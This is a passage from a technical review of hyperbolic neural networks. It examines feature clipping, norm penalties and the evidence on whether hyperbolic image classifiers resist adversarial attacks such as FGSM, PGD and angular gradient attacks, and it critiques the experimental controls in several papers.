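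They then embedded small trees in two-dimensional hyperbolic space, trying to make distances between points match distances along the branches. Besides the two models, they tried storing ordinary vectors and mapping them into hyperbolic space only to compute distances. They trained each method for 30,000 passes. The results below are for one of the trees. A lower worst-case distortion is better, and the diameter measures how far the points spread out.

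| Method | Worst-case distortion | Diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré ball | 4.05 | 4.9 |
| Lorentz model | 2.45 | 10.2 |
| Ordinary vectors, mapped | 2.32 | 10.9 |

A network with ordinary layers and a hyperbolic classifier also works by storing ordinary vectors and mapping them into the ball. Guo and colleagues blame this combination for vanishing gradients, but storing and mapping ordinary vectors gave the lowest distortion for this tree. The trees were far smaller than r = 15 would allow, so the experiment doesn't show what happens near the edge.

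*GGBall* (2025), a paper on generating graphs, chooses the ball over the Lorentz model because the ball's bounded coordinates can't diverge. In a test that mapped vectors into each model and back, the ball's errors stayed within about 10⁻¹⁵ in every dimension tested, while the Lorentz model's became enormous in high dimensions. The test shows that the ball can store embeddings accurately, but it doesn't measure whether training can move them.

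Klein and colleagues found that long feature vectors cause problems in both the ball and the Lorentz model when a program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which they tested mostly on video games. In the ball, the gradient of a common hyperbolic classifier includes a division by (1 − c‖x‖²)², which approaches zero near the edge, so the gradient can explode there. The Lorentz classifier avoids this division, but the model's exponential map has a radial slope of cosh(√c‖v‖). With c = 1, that slope is 1.5 when v has length 1, 74 at length 5 and 1.6 million at length 15. Feature length therefore has to be limited in both models.

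One hyperbolic system replaced clipping with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, followed by a layer that learns a suitable scale. It scored 52% higher than earlier hyperbolic systems on unseen levels of a set of video games. It also used the Lorentz model and a different loss for predicting future rewards, so the limit on the norm may account for only part of the gain.

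### Adding a penalty to clipping

A norm penalty can also work alongside clipping. In April 2026, Grosso, Fonio and colleagues, in *When Curvature Counts*, presented HypPNet, a network that assigns each image to the class whose learned prototype is nearest in hyperbolic distance. They clip the features, map them into the ball and add a penalty to the loss:

−λ · d · log(1 − ‖z‖²).

Here λ sets the penalty's strength and is not the conformal factor, d is the number of dimensions, and z is the embedding in the ball. They omit the 2 from the conformal factor, which only rescales the steps in the ball. Unlike ‖z‖², this penalty has no upper limit. Since 1 − ‖z‖² equals sech²(‖v‖), the logarithmic part is 2 ln cosh(‖v‖), or about 2‖v‖ − 1.4 for long vectors. It grows almost linearly with hyperbolic distance, so it keeps pulling embeddings inwards even near the edge, as long as clipping hasn't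 removed the radial gradient.

Grosso and colleagues report that the penalty improved accuracy on all three of their datasets and at every embedding size they tried. A strength of 0.1 worked best in low dimensions and 0.01 in high ones. The full method scored 77.0% on CIFAR-100 with 100 dimensions, compared with 75.8% for a similar Euclidean network and 75.3% for one with normalised features. On bird photographs with 200 dimensions, it scored 49.5%, compared with 45.0% and 42.5% for those two networks. With eight dimensions, it scored slightly lower than the normalised network on CIFAR-100. The results are averages of three runs.

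Prototypes also had to be kept away from the edge of the ball. Grosso and colleagues started every prototype coordinate between −0.05 and 0.05, because prototypes that began close to the edge had vanishing gradients and prevented the network from learning well. Kasarla and colleagues, who fix their prototypes before training the network, multiply them by 0.95 to make training more stable. This keeps each prototype within a hyperbolic distance of about 3.7 from the centre, the distance a feature vector of length 1.8 would reach.

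## Are classifiers with clipped hyperbolic features harder to attack?

Guo and colleagues found that clipped hyperbolic classifiers resisted FGSM and PGD better than Euclidean ones, but their experiments don't show why. They used standard gradient attacks with small perturbations, and they report that the two kinds of network reach similar robust accuracy after adversarial training. In a later comparison on CIFAR-100, a hyperbolic classifier was slightly easier to attack than a Euclidean one.

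### Attacks on ordinarily trained networks

The main experiments compare a Euclidean network with a hyperbolic network whose features are clipped at r = 1. Neither network was trained on attacked images. The table lists the attacks and their budgets beside the budget researchers usually allow.

| Dataset | Attack | Budgets tested | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3 |
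| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 0.8/255, 1.6/255, 3.2/255 | 8/255 |

The clipped network was more accurate than the Euclidean one in all eleven tests. Differences in clean accuracy can't explain this, because they were at most 0.05 points on both datasets. Guo and colleagues plot the accuracies under attack but don't list them. Their supplement also shows ten randomly chosen digits after an FGSM attack. The Euclidean network classified five correctly and the clipped one seven, but ten digits are too few to prove anything.

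The largest attack budget tested on CIFAR-10 is 40% of the usual 8/255. Small budgets make sense for comparing networks without adversarial training, which lose nearly all their accuracy at 8/255. But the results provide little evidence about clipping as a defence, because an attacker with the usual budget would probably defeat both networks.

The attacks are also weak by current standards. Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that seven steps of PGD can miss adversarial images that twenty steps find. Researchers now usually add AutoAttack. Guo and colleagues ran only FGSM at the usual MNIST budget.

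### Training on a weak attack, testing on a stronger one

Guo and colleagues state that adversarial training makes hyperbolic and Euclidean networks about equally robust, but they give no figures for this. They report a different experiment, in which they trained networks on FGSM images at ε = 0.05 and then attacked them with FGSM at larger values of ε. The table gives MNIST accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs. The "unclipped" network is their hyperbolic baseline, which clips at r = 15 for numerical reasons.

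| Network | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 94.51 ± 0.32 | 67.85 ± 2.12 | 42.18 ± 1.32 |
| Hyperbolic, unclipped | 81.08 ± 4.03 | 46.57 ± 2.09 | 17.21 ± 3.27 |
| Hyperbolic, clipped | 93.34 ± 0.16 | 74.97 ± 1.02 | 46.27 ± 1.88 |

The Euclidean network led by 1.2 points at ε = 0.1, but the clipped network led by 7.1 points at 0.2 and 4.1 points at 0.3. These gaps are large compared with the spread between runs, so the ranking depends on the attack budget. The clipped network seems to handle attacks much larger than those it trained on better than the Euclidean network does.

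However, a designer who expects attacks at ε = 0.3 would train at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy at that ε under 40 steps of PGD, a much stronger attack than FGSM. Both networks in the table lost more than half their accuracy to FGSM.

Lowering r from 15 to 1 raised the hyperbolic network's accuracy by 12.3, 28.4 and 29.1 points. This is the only comparison in which the networks differed only in clipping. But the baseline network was poorly trained. With ordinary training, it was already 4.7 points behind the clipped network on clean digits. Part of the gain therefore comes from fixing a training problem, and nobody knows how much comes from robustness.

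### What the experiments can't separate

Guo and colleagues tentatively suggest that clipping reduces the adversarial noise as it passes through the network, and they leave a systematic study to future work. But clipping shrinks a long feature vector and an attacker's change to it by the same factor, so the attacker still has to turn the vector by the same angle.

Clipping can block attacks that change only the length of the feature vector, though. Suppose a linear head has weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a bias of 2 for the first class. The feature vector (3, 4) scores 5 and 4, so the first class wins. At three times the length, (9, 12), it scores 11 and 12, so the second class wins. With clipping at r = 1, both vectors become (0.6, 0.8), which scores 2.6 and 0.8, so the first class wins in both cases. A hyperbolic classifier behaves similarly when its hyperplanes don't pass through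 the centre of the ball, since an embedding can then cross one by moving straight outwards.

With the example's bias of 2 and features no longer than 1, a network could never predict the second class, so one trained with clipping would have to learn a smaller bias. More importantly, the example doesn't require hyperbolic space, so clipping might help a Euclidean network just as much. The most important control missing from the experiments is a Euclidean network with clipped features.

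| Classifier | Features clipped at r = 1 | Features not clipped at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Not tested | Tested |
| Hyperbolic | Tested | Tested only after FGSM training |

The main experiments changed both the classifier and the clipping. If a clipped Euclidean network resisted attacks as well as the clipped hyperbolic one, clipping would be enough to explain the gain. If the clipped Euclidean network did no better than the unclipped one, the gain would depend on hyperbolic geometry, either alone or together with clipping.

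The gain could also come from a weaker attack. With r = 1, no embedding is more than 2 units from the centre of the ball, so the logits stay small unless the class weights grow to compensate. Small logits can cause PGD to miss adversarial examples, as happened with logit squeezing and label smoothing. A targeted attack, or one that multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss, would show whether the same thing happened here.

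An attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a more general test of whether PGD's gradient is misleading. If it found adversarial images that PGD had missed at the same budget, the gradient must have been misleading, but finding fewer than PGD would be little evidence that the gradient was reliable.

An adaptive attack could keep clipping when running the network but leave it out when computing the gradient, as in BPDA. When a feature vector is longer than the clipping radius r, clipping removes the gradient along the vector, so the gradient PGD uses doesn't show that shortening the vector could help. For a vector of length 1.05, a small reduction would bring it inside the radius, where its length affects the output again and the attack might be able to move it across a nearby hyperplane.

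Some evidence suggests that the clipped network does not mask gradients. At r = 1 the exponential map's slopes stay well above zero, so it can't flatten the gradient as the saturated sigmoids of 2017 did. Normalising the features also made Pang and colleagues' two-step attack stronger, and clipping should help PGD in the same way. The clipped network may therefore be slightly more robust, but only the missing attacks could confirm it.

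Another option is to test with attacks designed for hyperbolic networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes, 2024) proposed hyperbolic versions of a one-step gradient attack and PGD. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (2025) keeps only the part of the gradient that changes the embedding's direction, and reports that this did more damage than FGSM to fully hyperbolic networks. None of these attacks existed when Guo and colleagues ran their tests. Square Attack and AutoAttack did, but the supplement to the conference version repeats the table above and adds none of the missing controls.

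### A contrary result on CIFAR-100

In *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, Bdeir, Schwethelm and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. They attacked a Euclidean network and two hybrids that have ordinary layers followed by a hyperbolic classifier. One hybrid follows the design of Guo and colleagues, which uses the Poincaré ball, and the other uses the Lorentz model. The attack budgets are the same as in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five trained networks.

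| Attack and budget | Euclidean | Poincaré hybrid | Lorentz hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| FGSM, 0.8/255 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| FGSM, 1.6/255 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| FGSM, 3.2/255 | 40.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |
| PGD, 0.8/255 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| PGD, 1.6/255 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| PGD, 3.2/255 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 27.2 |

The Poincaré hybrid was less accurate than the Euclidean network under all six attacks. The gap grew from half a point on clean images to about 2.5 points at the largest attack budget, so lower clean accuracy explains only part of it. The Lorentz hybrid was slightly less accurate than the Euclidean network at the two smaller budgets and slightly more accurate at the largest. Bdeir and colleagues conclude that hybrids can be more vulnerable than Euclidean networks, and note that this contradicts the earlier paper.

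Bdeir and colleagues don't give a clipping radius for the Poincaré hybrid in their description of the experiment, but they probably clipped its features. Its clean accuracy was close to the Euclidean network's, as was that of Guo and colleagues' clipped network, while Guo and colleagues' unclipped baseline was four points behind on CIFAR-100. The two studies also used different datasets, networks and training recipes, and Bdeir and colleagues' recipe was tuned for Euclidean networks. Even so, a general protective effect of clipped hyperbolic features should have survived these differences. These tests also used only FGSM and PGD, so gradient masking could affect either side of the comparison.

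### Training for a large hyperbolic margin

Another approach is to train the hyperbolic classifier directly for robustness. In *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space*, Weber, Zaheer and colleagues (2020) studied how to find a hyperplane that separates two classes with a large margin, which is the hyperbolic distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. If the margin is 0.5, a training point's embedding must move by at least 0.5 for the point to change class.

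Ordinary gradient descent finds such a hyperplane eventually, but it can be very slow. Weber and colleagues construct a training set of just two points for which the number of steps grows exponentially with the margin. They therefore use a form of adversarial training. In each round, the algorithm moves every sampled training point to wherever the loss is highest within a hyperbolic distance of α, then updates the classifier on the moved points it misclassifies.

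Their main theorem states that if some hyperplane separates the original points with margin γ, the algorithm achieves a margin of

γ / cosh(α).

The number of steps it needs is polynomial in cosh(α)/sinh(γ). With γ = 1, the guaranteed margin is 0.97 for α = 0.25 and 0.65 for α = 1.

The theorem assumes that a hyperplane can separate the two classes perfectly, that the loss is smooth and always falls as a point moves further to the correct side, and that the lengths of the points, the perturbed points and the weights are bounded. Bounding the embeddings affects only the speed of training. The step size in the theorem is proportional to 1/R², where R is the product of the length limits for points and weights, but the guaranteed margin doesn't depend on R.

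This is a theoretical reason clipping could help training. In the Lorentz model, a point at distance d from the origin has a Euclidean length of √cosh(2d), which is about 15,600 at d = 10 but only 5.2 at d = 2. If nothing else changed, keeping all points within a distance of 2 instead of 10 would allow steps almost nine million times as large.

Weber and colleagues also analysed a hyperbolic perceptron, a simpler algorithm that corrects the classifier after each mistake, and claimed that it converges in a number of steps proportional to 1/sinh(γ). *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms* (2021) reports that this perceptron does not converge and that it exceeded the claimed number of steps in simulations. *Highly Scalable and Provably Accurate Classification in Poincare Balls* (2021) gives counterexamples to what appears to be the same algorithm. It proves that a different perceptron converges,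 again assuming that the points lie in a bounded region.

The result for adversarial training may have a similar problem, because its proof extends the analysis of a perceptron trained on moved points. That analysis relies on a lemma that the best hyperplane still separates all original and moved points with a margin of at least γ/cosh(α). The lemma isn't always true. For example, let γ = α = 1, and let a training point be 1 unit from the best hyperplane. If the current classifier's boundary lies between the point and that hyperplane, the attack can move the point 1 unit onto the hyperplane. The margin is then zero, although it should be at least 0.65 according to the lemma. The corresponding Euclidean result that Weber and colleagues cite has a margin of γ − α, which is zero here.

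The experiments don't depend on the proof. Weber and colleagues embedded part of ImageNet's tree of categories in hyperbolic space and trained classifiers to separate two classes of 1,648 and 1,287 examples. As they raised α from 0 to 1, the margin grew, but so did the loss on moved points. In another test, on two branches of the tree, a hyperbolic classifier made no errors with eight-dimensional embeddings, while a Euclidean one performed poorly even with sixteen dimensions.

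The embeddings came from each example's place in the category tree, not from its pixels, and the attacker moved the embeddings directly, so none of this tests an attack on an image. To protect an image, a designer would also need to limit the network's slope. Murari and colleagues did this only for artificial points already in hyperbolic space.

Clipping may also conflict with the reason for choosing hyperbolic space. Weber and colleagues prove that embedding a tree in two-dimensional hyperbolic space leaves the margin almost unchanged, whereas a Euclidean embedding can shrink it considerably. But large trees need the space far from the centre. In the hyperbolic plane, a disk of radius 10 has an area of about 69,000. Clipping at r = 1 leaves only a disk of radius 2, which has an area of 17, not much more than the 13 of a flat disk with the same radius.

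### Using the region near the edge

In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the region near the edge of the Poincaré ball, which clipping avoids. They fine-tune CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs with a hierarchy of labels, in which a wolf is also a canine and a carnivore. The exponential map carries CLIP's text and image embeddings into the ball, and penalties in the loss keep general categories closer to the centre and specific ones closer to the edge. The embeddings are not clipped to a small radius, but are kept a tiny distance inside the edge for numerical stability. A general category is represented visually by a hyperbolic average of its images. Each training attack uses a single perturbation chosen to raise the loss at every level of the hierarchy.

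They argue that the available margin grows without limit near the edge. Their margin compares an image's distance from the text of the nearest wrong class with its distance from the text of the correct class, assuming that all these embeddings have the same Euclidean norm η. For a ball of radius 1, and without the temperature factor, it is

m = arcosh(1 + kβ′) − arcosh(1 + kβ), where k = 4η²/(1 − η²)².

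β is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the image and the correct text, and β′ is the same quantity for the wrong text. If the image embedding points in the same direction as the correct text's and at right angles to the wrong text's, the margin is 1.7 at η = 0.5, 3.3 at η = 0.76 (the limit for features clipped at r = 1) and 9.9 at η = 0.99.

The margin is unlimited only if the image and the correct text line up perfectly. Otherwise, as Dong and colleagues note, the norm stops mattering near the edge, and the margin approaches ln(β′/β). If the image is 10 degrees away from the correct text, this limit is 4.2, compared with 2.7 at η = 0.76, so clipping would reduce the margin by about a third.

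A larger margin of this kind doesn't by itself make an image harder to attack. When all embeddings have the same norm, the nearest text is the one at the smallest angle. If two texts are at right angles and an image is aligned with one of them, the attacker has to turn the image's embedding by 45 degrees, whatever η is. The margin is larger near the edge, but the same turn also covers a greater hyperbolic distance. A turn of 0.1 radians moves an embedding by 0.36 at η = 0.76 and by 4.6 at η = 0.99.

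Dong and colleagues' comparison with Euclidean space also favours the ball, because it uses equal norms below 1, where the Euclidean margin can't exceed 2. Euclidean features can have norms much larger than 1, and their margin also grows without limit as the norm increases.

Their argument for robustness relies partly on large margins. They also expect the margins to differ in size between levels of the hierarchy, so that attacking all the levels at once produces more general perturbations for the network to learn from.

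They tested this on 15 image datasets with 20-step PGD, AutoAttack, and CW, the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Besides TeCoA and FARE, they compared their method with PMG-FT, which adds a penalty on changes in the features, and AoS, which aligns groups of image and text embeddings. The table gives average accuracies in percent at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
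|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| PMG-FT | 57.4 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| FARE | 59.7 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| AoS | 61.7 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 42.2 |
| Hierarchical (Dong and colleagues) | 62.1 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 42.7 |

Undefended CLIP scored 64.9% on clean images and 7.2% under PGD. The hierarchical method beat TeCoA by 5.1 points under AutoAttack but AoS by half a point. Using five category trees instead of one raised its accuracy under PGD to 45.4%. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points more than PGD did, so there is little sign of gradient masking. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested with perturbations of up to 4/255, the hierarchical method scored 14.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 14.1% for AoS and 13.0% for TeCoA.

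These results show that a network can use the outer part of the ball in adversarial training and still do well under strong attacks, but they don't show that the ball was responsible. At test time, Dong and colleagues follow the protocol of earlier fine-tuning methods, which appears to compare embeddings by cosine similarity. The exponential map at the origin doesn't change a vector's direction, so if they did use cosine similarity, hyperbolic geometry could affect the results only through the trained weights.

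The version that comes closest to isolating the effect of the geometry also trains on general categories but averages the image features in ordinary Euclidean space. The table compares it with other versions, in percent. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack when the task is to name the general category.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, general categories |
|---|---|---|---|
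| TeCoA, no hierarchy | 52.6 | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| Hierarchy, Euclidean | 53.2 | 38.2 | 55.4 |
| Hierarchy, hyperbolic, without the extra penalties | 59.3 | 40.6 | – |
| Full method | 62.1 | 42.7 | 57.1 |

Dong and colleagues credit hyperbolic space for the full method's 4.6-point advantage over the Euclidean version under AutoAttack. But the full method also includes the penalties that arrange embeddings by depth and keep images close to their class's text. Without those penalties, the gap is 2.4 points. Even that may not be due to geometry, because the hyperbolic version has other features that the Euclidean one may lack. In separate tests on the full method, comparing each class with unrelated categories one level up and down added about 1.3 points, and attacking the text as well as the image added about 0.9. For general categories, most of the full method's gain over TeCoA came from training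 on the hierarchy, since the Euclidean version achieved 8.2 of the 9.9 points.

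## Do fully hyperbolic networks stay robust under attacks made for them?

In some tests, fully hyperbolic networks resist one-step attacks better than Euclidean networks of the same size, and attacks adapted to curved space don't remove this advantage. But they are not robust. Twenty steps of ordinary PGD cut one such network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.2% to 18.4%, using perturbations less than half the usual size. Experiments on the same kind of network suggest that attacks succeed mainly by changing the direction of the feature vector, which a limit on its length doesn't prevent.

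### Hyperbolic operations in every layer

The hyperbolic image classifiers discussed so far are mostly hybrids, which use hyperbolic space only in the last step. In a fully hyperbolic network, every layer maps hyperbolic points to hyperbolic points. *Poincaré ResNet* (van Spengler, Berkhout and Mettes, 2023) introduced one of the first such networks for images, rebuilding each part of a residual network in the Poincaré ball.

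The exponential map first places each pixel, a vector of three colour values, in a three-dimensional ball. A convolutional layer then combines neighbouring pixels. Joining their vectors end to end can give a vector outside the ball (two vectors of length 0.8 give one of length 1.13), so the layer maps them back to ordinary space, rescales and joins them, and maps the result into the ball again. The network also applies the ReLU in ordinary space, mapping vectors out of the ball beforehand and back in afterwards. Shortcut connections use Möbius addition, a form of vector addition whose result always stays inside the ball.

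After joining the vectors, the convolutional layer applies a hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication. For each output k, it computes a score vₖ, which is a weighted signed distance from the input point to a hyperplane. It then turns the scores into a new point:

y = w / (1 + √(1 + c‖w‖²)), where wₖ = sinh(√c vₖ)/√c.

The denominator is always larger than √c‖w‖, so y stays inside the ball. With a single output, the formula reduces to y = tanh(√c v/2)/√c, and the hyperbolic distance from the centre to y is exactly |v|. A score of 50 therefore produces a coordinate just inside the edge, but in exact arithmetic the next layer still receives a point 50 units from the centre. The ball bounds the coordinates in every layer but does not limit how far an attack can move a point in hyperbolic distance.

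Bdeir and colleagues built their fully hyperbolic network in the Lorentz model, which doesn't bound the coordinates. They adopted feature clipping so that they could train in 32-bit arithmetic.

The curvature, set by c, also affects training. In a small 20-layer Poincaré network, c = 1 gave lower accuracy than c = 0.1 or c = 0.01. Van Spengler and colleagues explain that a smaller c makes the ball larger, so floating-point numbers can represent its points more easily. They chose c = 0.1, which gives the ball a radius of about 3.2.

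### The first test and its batch statistics

Van Spengler and colleagues (2023) compared three 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10: one fully hyperbolic, one Euclidean and one hybrid. All three had similar accuracy on clean images. Under FGSM attacks with budgets of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2/255, they found the fully hyperbolic network more resistant than the Euclidean one. They plot the accuracies but don't list them. The largest budget was 40% of the usual one, as in the tests of clipped hyperbolic classifiers, and the paper reports no attack stronger than FGSM.

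Batch normalisation complicates the comparison. It rescales activations by their mean and variance. At test time, an ordinary network uses running averages of these statistics from training, but the Poincaré network computes them from the current batch of test images. Running averages made the Euclidean networks slightly more accurate on clean images but far more vulnerable to attack, so Van Spengler and colleagues made those networks use the current batch too.

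This makes the comparison fairer but also shows that a choice unrelated to curvature can greatly change the measured robustness. When a network uses batch statistics, its prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. An attack on the whole batch also changes the statistics the network uses to rescale the images, which may undo part of the attack. A system that classifies images one at a time would compute different statistics, so its robustness could differ.

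### Attacks that follow the curvature

An ordinary gradient attack moves its input along a straight line. The counterpart in a curved space is a geodesic, which is the shortest path between nearby points. In 2024, van Spengler and colleagues adapted the fast gradient method (FGM), which follows the gradient itself where FGSM uses only its signs. Their version is

x′ = expₓ(α∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where J is the loss and α sets the step size. The exponential map at x, expₓ, gives the point reached by travelling along a geodesic in the direction of the gradient. In flat space, expₓ(v) is just x + v, so the formula becomes ordinary FGM. The curved version of PGD repeats this step and, whenever a step exceeds the budget, returns to the nearest permitted point in hyperbolic distance.

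They first tried the one-step attack on artificial points in a disk, with four overlapping classes and a hyperbolic classifier that was 86.7% accurate. The curved and straight-line attacks moved each point the same hyperbolic distance. Geodesics bend towards the edge of the disk, which seemed to help the curved attack when the gradient pointed inwards and hinder it when the gradient pointed outwards. The straight-line attack did more damage with cross-entropy, the most effective loss they tried, while the curved attack did more with the second most effective, which lowers the highest logit. They warn that these results depend heavily on the data and the classifier.

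For the image tests, they trained Poincaré and Euclidean residual networks with the same depths, widths and number of training passes, again with c = 0.1. The table gives the networks' clean accuracies in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 20 layers | CIFAR-10, 32 layers | CIFAR-100, 20 layers | CIFAR-100, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré | 86.2 | 87.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Euclidean | 84.9 | 86.0 | 54.3 | 56.4 |

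Under the ordinary one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the two 20-layer networks performed about equally, but the 32-layer Poincaré network was notably more robust than the Euclidean one. Van Spengler and colleagues again show the accuracies under attack only as curves. They report a very similar pattern on CIFAR-100, which makes it less likely that the gap at 32 layers arose by chance. They don't mention whether the Euclidean networks used running averages. If they did, that could explain part of the gap, although it should have affected the 20-layer networks too.

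The curved attack gave almost the same results. They applied it to image pixels after mapping them into the ball, and chose the step so that the original image changed by the intended amount. They suggest that hyperbolic space is almost flat over the region these small perturbations cover.

The map also distorts the pixels very little. If colour values range from 0 to 1, a white pixel has length 1.73. With c = 0.1, the map's radial slope is 0.75 and its angular slope is 0.91 for a white pixel, while both are 1 for a black pixel. An ordinary attack already accounts for the later hyperbolic layers, because backpropagation passes through all of them. The curved attack changes only the step at the input, so it had little chance of finding perturbations that the ordinary attack misses.

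The two kinds of network made different mistakes under attack. Attacks easily caused the Poincaré networks to classify dogs as cats, and the Euclidean ones to classify trucks as ships. These differences remained under the curved attack, and van Spengler and colleagues conclude that different geometries lead networks to learn different patterns. However, two Euclidean networks trained from different random starting weights might also fail on different pairs of classes. Without comparing such networks, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from geometry.

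### Ten steps that did no better than one

Van Spengler and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD, with ten steps of half the budget each. They found the results nearly identical to FGM's, so they show only FGM's. This suggests their PGD attack was weak, because several steps usually lower the accuracy of a network without adversarial training much more than one step does.

Later results on the same architecture support this. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (Jo, Yang and Kim, AAAI 2026) trained Poincaré networks with the 2023 settings and attacked them with twenty steps of PGD, each a quarter of the budget. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the 20-layer network had an accuracy of 84.8% and the 32-layer network 86.2%.

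| Budget | FGSM, 20 layers | FGSM, 32 layers | PGD, 20 layers | PGD, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4/255 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 31.8 | 29.0 |
| 3.2/255 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| 8/255 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

At 3.2/255, PGD lowered the 32-layer network's accuracy by 41 points more than FGSM did. The 2024 attack may have used a different budget. At very small budgets the loss is almost linear, so one step can work as well as ten. Its steps may also have been too short, because the 2024 paper's formula multiplies the step size by the raw gradient, which is tiny for confidently classified images. The paper's text and captions also give different names for the one-step attack, FGM and FGSM, so the norm of the budget is unclear.

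The stronger attack also reversed the ranking by depth. The 32-layer network was 4 to 5 points more accurate than the 20-layer one under FGSM, but 1 to 3 points less accurate under PGD. In the 2024 tests, the Poincaré network had beaten the Euclidean one only at 32 layers, and only under attacks that did no more damage than a single-step attack. A stronger attack might remove that advantage too, but Jo and colleagues didn't test a Euclidean network.

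Even their PGD attack may have missed adversarial images. At 8/255, it left the 32-layer network with 9.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. Raising the budget from 3.2/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by only two points. By contrast, Auto-PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Kanai and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.0%. The Poincaré network could be slightly more robust, or PGD could be getting stuck on some images. Jo and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, either of which could help distinguish these explanations.

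### Length or direction

Jo and colleagues wanted to know which part of a feature vector's movement causes the errors. Let h be the feature vector of a clean image, expressed as an ordinary vector at the centre of the ball, and let Δh be the change that FGSM causes. With u = h/‖h‖, they split the change into

radial part = (uᵀΔh)u and angular part = Δh − (uᵀΔh)u.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and the attack moves h by (−0.2, 1.4). The radial part is (0.6, 0.8), which lengthens h from 5 to 6 without turning it. The angular part is (−0.8, 0.6), which turns h by about 11 degrees and barely changes its length.

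They tested the two parts separately on the 32-layer Poincaré network, using CIFAR-100 and a budget of 8/255.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.44 |
| Radial part of the FGSM change | 53.44 |
| Angular part of the FGSM change | 25.56 |
| Full FGSM attack | 19.67 |
| Angular attack | 13.93 |

In this test, the radial part had no effect on accuracy, while the angular part alone caused 27.9 of the 33.8 points that FGSM removed. The first result wasn't guaranteed, because changing the length of the feature vector can change a hyperbolic classifier's prediction even if every hyperplane passes through the centre, whereas it can't change the prediction of a bias-free linear head. For example, with c = 1, suppose two classes have weights of 1 and 2, and their hyperplanes' directions have cosines of 0.9 and 0.4 with the feature vector. At length 0.1, the weighted distances are 0.18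 and 0.16, so the classifier picks the first class. At length 1, they are 1.90 and 2.33, so it picks the second.

The other 5.9 points don't show that length matters by itself, because the radial part of an attack can do damage by turning the vector further. If an attack moves a vector of length 5 by 1 at right angles, it turns the vector by 11.3 degrees. If it also shortens the vector by 1, the turn becomes 14.0 degrees. Clipping the resulting vector doesn't undo the extra turn, since clipping keeps the vector's direction.

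If attacks generally work by changing a vector's direction, a limit on its length can't block them. But the experiment that separated the angular and radial parts covers only one network, one dataset, one attack budget and a one-step attack, FGSM. The angular part may also have done more damage because it was larger. With 32 features, as in the 2023 design, a random step has on average only 1/32 of its squared length in the radial direction. Jo and colleagues don't report the sizes of the two parts, and a fairer test would give them equal length. FGSM also doesn't specifically target the vector's length, so an attack that does might do more damage by changing it. And the experiment had no Euclidean network for comparison, so it can't show whether hyperbolic networks are especially vulnerable to changes in direction.

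### An attack that turns the features

The last row of the table is Jo and colleagues' own attack, the angular gradient sign method. It first runs FGSM to find the angular part of the movement, a. It then returns to the original image and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the inner product of h and a, which pushes the features further along a. A multi-step version repeats the process. The table compares these attacks with FGSM and PGD on the 32-layer Poincaré network, with accuracies in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

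| Dataset and budget | FGSM | Angular, one step | PGD | Angular, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3.2/255 | 59.1 | 48.1 | 18.4 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.2 | 41.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 3.2/255 | 24.6 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 3.2/255 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The angular attacks did more damage than their ordinary counterparts in every row. But ordinary PGD did more damage than the one-step angular attack in every row except the last, so an ordinary attack with enough steps seems to find most of the harmful changes in angle anyway.

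The one-step comparison also favours the angular attack because it needs two gradient computations, while FGSM needs only one. Jo and colleagues don't report a two-gradient version that keeps the radial part, so the gain may come from the second gradient rather than from removing the radial part.

Jo and colleagues repeated the tests on the 20-layer network with an ℓ2 limit, and the angular attacks again did more damage. The stated budgets are hard to interpret. At 3.2/255, PGD lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.8% to 32.8%. Taken literally, that budget would let the attacker change a single colour value by only 3.2 brightness steps, or many values by far less. Such small changes could hardly lower accuracy that much, so they probably scaled the budget.

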